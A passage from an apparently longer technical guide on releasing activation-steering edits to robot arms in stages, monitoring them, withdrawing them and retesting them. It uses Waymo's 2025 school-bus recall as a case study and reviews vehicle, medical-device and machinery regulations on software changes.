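Trials from different rows cannot be added together. A clean record in simulation puts an upper bound only on the rate of simulated collisions, so if a real arm has 598 clean trials, earlier simulated runs do not add to that total.

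## Wider use, withdrawal and retesting after changes

An edit that has passed its tests on one robot still has to work on others that operate in different rooms and have different camera mounts and joint wear. As a precaution, teams usually release the edit in stages, putting it on a few robots first and adding more only if those behave well.

Sanghi (2026), an engineer who works on self-driving industrial vehicles, describes the practice in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*. Before the release, the team agrees on "health gates", which are measurements with fixed limits and a set observation period. The release expands only while every measurement stays within its limits. Sanghi gives the example of an update that works correctly but uses more computing time, so that parts of the software begin to drop out or restart on vehicles with one configuration. These faults look random across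 a whole fleet, but they are obvious in a small first group, while the update is still easy to pause. A limit on the slowest 5% of computing cycles would catch the problem. Steering needs the same limit, since the slowest version of SteerAct took a third longer to make each decision. Sanghi writes from experience and gives no figures on how often such gates catch a fault.

### Why a few robots first may not be enough

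Suppose ten robots run an edit for a week, at 1,000 runs each, before the team extends it to 1,000 robots.

| How often the edit causes harm | Chance that ten robots show it in a week | Harms per week on 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

If the harm in the first row is a dropped plastic cup, staged release works very well. The ten robots drop about ten cups, the team withdraws the edit, and the other 990 robots drop none. If the harm is a crushed hand, the same release injures about ten people by the end of the week. Withdrawing the edit then prevents further injuries but does not undo the ones that have already happened.

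In the last row, the first group will almost certainly go a week without injuring anyone, but the full fleet will then injure someone about once a week. Ten robots would have to run with the edit for nearly six years to have a 95% chance of showing the fault.

For irreversible effects, the gates therefore have to use earlier signals, such as interlock stops and narrow clearances. It also helps to stage the expansion by the severity of possible accidents as well as by the number of robots. An edit can go first to benches where the worst likely result is a dropped cup, then to benches with glassware, and only later to places where people reach in. Leaving some robots at each site unedited provides a fair comparison for the gates.

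### A recall that did not end the violations

Public records of faulty releases are much better for self-driving cars than for robot arms. The case below concerns an ordinary Waymo software update, with no reported use of activation steering or other edits to a network's activations.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

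Waymo had not changed the features that caused the cars to move. Those features malfunctioned because an earlier step in the software gave them different predictions. An activation edit carries the same risk because it changes numbers that every later layer uses.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past it. Waymo later identified this as the first known event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, which reached all 3,067 affected vehicles in steps between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations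 linked to the fault, and no collisions.

Little information about the testing is public. Waymo wrote only that the rollout followed "successful validation". NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation, with the measures used and the results, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the validation was too narrow or whether the later violations had causes that no test of this fix would have covered.

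School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including some after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes one on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

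On this account, the car passed the bus for a different reason from the one given in the recall report. A fix can work as designed while the dangerous behaviour continues, so a team that withdraws or corrects an edit should keep counting instances of the behaviour, whatever their cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to judge whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not yet reached a finding.

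The fix may have helped even if most of the violations happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 37 school weeks passed between then and the new inquiry. If the count covers both periods and the number of cars stayed similar, about half of the violations would have come after the fix even if it prevented three-quarters of those that would otherwise have occurred.

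A fleet can also be slow to respond. Waymo decided on a fix 38 days after the first known event and had finished installing it by day 56. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, nine days into the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car already had the fix. Operators should introduce a new edit gradually, but make sure that an order to withdraw it reaches every robot at once. Any robot that cannot carry out the order should stop working.

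### What has to go out with the edit

NHTSA's letter is a good starting point for a release record because it lists what an investigator wants to know after something goes wrong.

| What NHTSA asked about each change | What to record for an edit |
|---|---|
| Its description and the reasons for it | The layer, the neurons or direction, the range of α and the intended effect |
| The versions before and after | A fingerprint of the weights and another of the edit |
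| Which vehicles received it | Each robot's serial number, cameras and gripper |
| Whether the old version was withdrawn, and when | Whether the unedited model is still on the robot and ready to run |
| Whether the changed part works with earlier versions | Every version of the weights on which the edit has passed its tests |
| Tests, measures and results | Results for each stage and situation, with the pass conditions |

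The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A steering edit can load on the wrong model without an error. In the $\pi_0$ version of their method, Häon and colleagues pass the network a list of neuron numbers and a value for α. Neuron 1,200 exists in every model of the same size, so the list would not show that someone had replaced the weights. The software should compare the fingerprints at start-up and stop if they differ.

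The record should also say where the edit may be active. Waymo has used limits of this kind while it worked on fixes. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. When cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving, as another NHTSA notice records. (The problem has not gone away. On 30 November 2026, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes. It is unclear whether those cars already had the earlier fix.)

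For a robot arm, the limit might be one task, a list of objects and one bench. A program outside the model should enforce it.

During use, the team can reverse the shadow-mode arrangement so that the edited copy controls the movements, while an unedited copy receives the same images and proposes movements that nobody carries out. Logging both copies' choices covers the situations that the edited model creates, which the earlier shadow log could not. Large disagreements show the team which moments to review, but not which copy is right, since the unedited copy may be in an unfamiliar position. If running a second copy takes too much computing power, the team can check one decision in ten live and replay the rest overnight.

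### When to switch it off

Before the release, the team should write down the conditions for switching off the intervention and who can give the order. Sanghi warns that a team that hasn't decided who has this authority will end up deciding during an incident. The limits below are invented examples for a robot arm at a shared bench.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The arm touches a person, or an interlock stops it with a hand in reach | Stop the arm and withdraw the edit from every robot |
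| A fingerprint or camera setting does not match the release record | Do not start |
| α stays at its cap for more than two seconds | Stop this arm |
| The disagreement with the unedited copy is larger than any in the tests | Stop this arm and review the scene |
| Interlock stops are twice as common as on unedited robots over 500 runs | Withdraw the edit from this group |

One event is enough for the top row, because waiting for a second to confirm the pattern could mean a second injury. The bottom row uses a count because a few stops will happen by chance.

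An order to withdraw an edit may also fail to reach the robot. Sanghi lists poor connections and partial installations among the common problems with vehicle updates, and a robot in a basement laboratory may be offline when the order goes out. One remedy is to give the edit a permit that expires. If the robot has not received a renewal within the past hour, it finishes its current run and starts no new runs with the edit on.

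The robot then needs a fallback, usually the unedited model, provided the team has tested it recently on the same hardware. If someone has replaced the camera since then, the fallback is as untested as the edit. Sanghi notes that a corrective update suits some faults better than a return to the old version, and Waymo chose a new fix over returning to its pre-August software. A corrected edit has to go through the stages again, so the old version should run in the meantime.

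### Switching off while the arm is moving

Removing an edit in the middle of a movement changes the commands to a moving machine. Suppose an edit makes an arm carry a beaker at 0.4 m/s, and the unedited model would carry it at 0.2 m/s. If the software removes the edit between two commands that are 0.05 seconds apart, the commanded speed drops by

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.2}{0.05} = 4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

An arm that can brake at only 2 m/s² will fall behind its commands, and the liquid may slop over the rim.

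Lowering α gradually would make the change less abrupt, but the model would also run at the strengths in between, some of which may be worse than either end. When Grant and colleagues blended recorded activations into a simulated run at a quarter of full strength, at least 12 of 35 runs neither switched to the recorded task nor completed the instructed one.

The best time to remove an edit is when the arm is still and its gripper is empty. A routine withdrawal can wait until the run ends, but an urgent one should start by triggering the stop circuit. Once the area is clear, a scripted routine can set down whatever the arm is holding and move the arm to a stored pose. The software can then remove the edit without the unedited model having to take over from an unfamiliar position.

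Before release, the team should rehearse withdrawing the edit while the arm is reaching for, gripping, lifting, carrying and placing a plastic beaker of water. Spills, drops and sudden movements during a rehearsal count against the edit, even if the arm worked perfectly until the team ordered the withdrawal.

### Changes that cancel earlier results

Test results apply only to the tested combination of model, edit, hardware and task. Fine-tuning is the change most likely to invalidate them without anyone noticing.

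Häon and colleagues report that the meaning of value vectors can shift over time and between models and tasks. Some directions seemed to keep their influence on behaviour after fine-tuning, but the researchers say they do not fully understand how fine-tuning affects steering. They compared the value vectors of $\pi_0$-FAST, a version of $\pi_0$ that outputs movements as tokens, before and after fine-tuning on DROID. Almost all the most significant changes involved action tokens, while common words from the DROID instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent.

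Rereading the word lists after fine-tuning is therefore an obvious but unreliable check. A tester may find the same neurons promoting "low" and conclude that the edit still works. But the link between those neurons and the arm's movements may have changed, which the word lists would not show.

Some simple geometry shows what a small shift can do. Let $d$ be the steering direction built on the old weights and $d'$ the direction that has the same effect in the new model, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. Then

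$$\alpha d = \alpha c\, d' + \alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}\; n$$

where $n$ is a direction at right angles to $d'$. With $c = 0.9$, the edit still delivers 90% of the intended push, but it also adds a push 44% as large as the original edit in a direction nobody chose. Raising α to make up the missing 10% increases the unwanted part to 48%. Whether that matters depends on what later layers do with $n$, which only a new test can show.

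Researchers could directly measure whether an edit survives fine-tuning by taking one that works on one version of a VLA, fine-tuning the model on a new task, and running the same edit again with random directions as a control. No such measurement on a robot model seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest evidence is the comparison of OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, whose activations were almost identical in the early layers and differed most in the last ones. In simulation, Häon and colleagues found that an "up" edit confined to early layers moved the arm about a twelfth as far, on average, as one confined to late layers. Edits may therefore work best in the part of the network that fine-tuning changes most. Until someone measures this, it is safest to assume that none of an edit's earlier results apply after fine-tuning.

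Other changes cancel less, and the table gives the earliest stage to repeat. The later stages then follow in order.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Restart at |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or a new patch | The direction, the choice of neurons, the SAE | Offline analysis |
| A second edit | Results for either edit alone | Offline analysis |
| New camera, lens or image format | The activations the edit was built for | Offline analysis, with new images |
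| New task or object | The situations the tests covered | Offline analysis, for the new scenes |
| New gripper | Clearances, grip force and stopping distance | Simulation, with the interlocks rechecked |
| Different computer, same numerical precision | Delay | Shadow mode |

Some changes are unplanned, such as when a cleaner knocks a camera or a supplier updates a driver. Each morning, the software can run the edited model on 50 stored images with fixed starting numbers and compare the predicted movements with saved ones. Any difference means the software has changed. To check the camera, the robot can photograph a fixed pattern on the bench before its first run of the day.

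### Rules for changing software in physical products

Regulators have dealt with software changes in cars and medical devices for years, but their rules contain little or nothing about activations. How those rules would apply to an edit that doesn't change the weights is therefore partly a matter of interpretation.

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to run an approved management system for software updates, keep track of versions, and check whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. It has been in force since 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, so it did not govern Waymo's recall. The regulation's definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a new steering vector or a new fixed value of α would almost certainly count, even with the same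 weights. Installing a controller that varies α while the vehicle drives would also count, but each adjustment it makes probably would not. If installing an update during driving could be unsafe, manufacturers must show how they will prevent the vehicle from being driven until the update is finished.

ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, sets out the engineering work behind vehicle updates, from planning to distribution. It would cover an edit that reaches vehicles as part of an update package. Sanghi points out that neither document requires a particular pattern of staged release.

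In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally get Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified future changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks they bring. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. An activation edit to a surgical robot's model would change the device even if the model's weights stayed the same. If the plan covers only retraining, the edit falls outside it and may need its own review. A plan could in principle include steering within a tested range of α, but the maker would have to supply a convincing test protocol, and there is little published evidence to base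 one on.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a voluntary standard for autonomous products that focuses on road vehicles, is instead based on a safety case. This is the developer's structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. When the product or its surroundings change, the developer has to check which steps still hold. Of the four approaches, this one fits an activation edit best, because the developer has to check whether the evidence still describes the machine's behaviour, whichever file changed.

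The closest European rule for a laboratory robot arm, unless it is a medical device, is the Machinery Regulation, which treats some later changes made "by physical or digital means" as substantial modifications. A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard, or increases a risk, enough that the machine needs certain further protective measures, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part of the machine it affects. A laboratory could therefore take on these duties if it buys an arm, adds an edit to make it faster and then has to rebuild the safety controls around the new speed, even if the edit leaves the model's weights unchanged.
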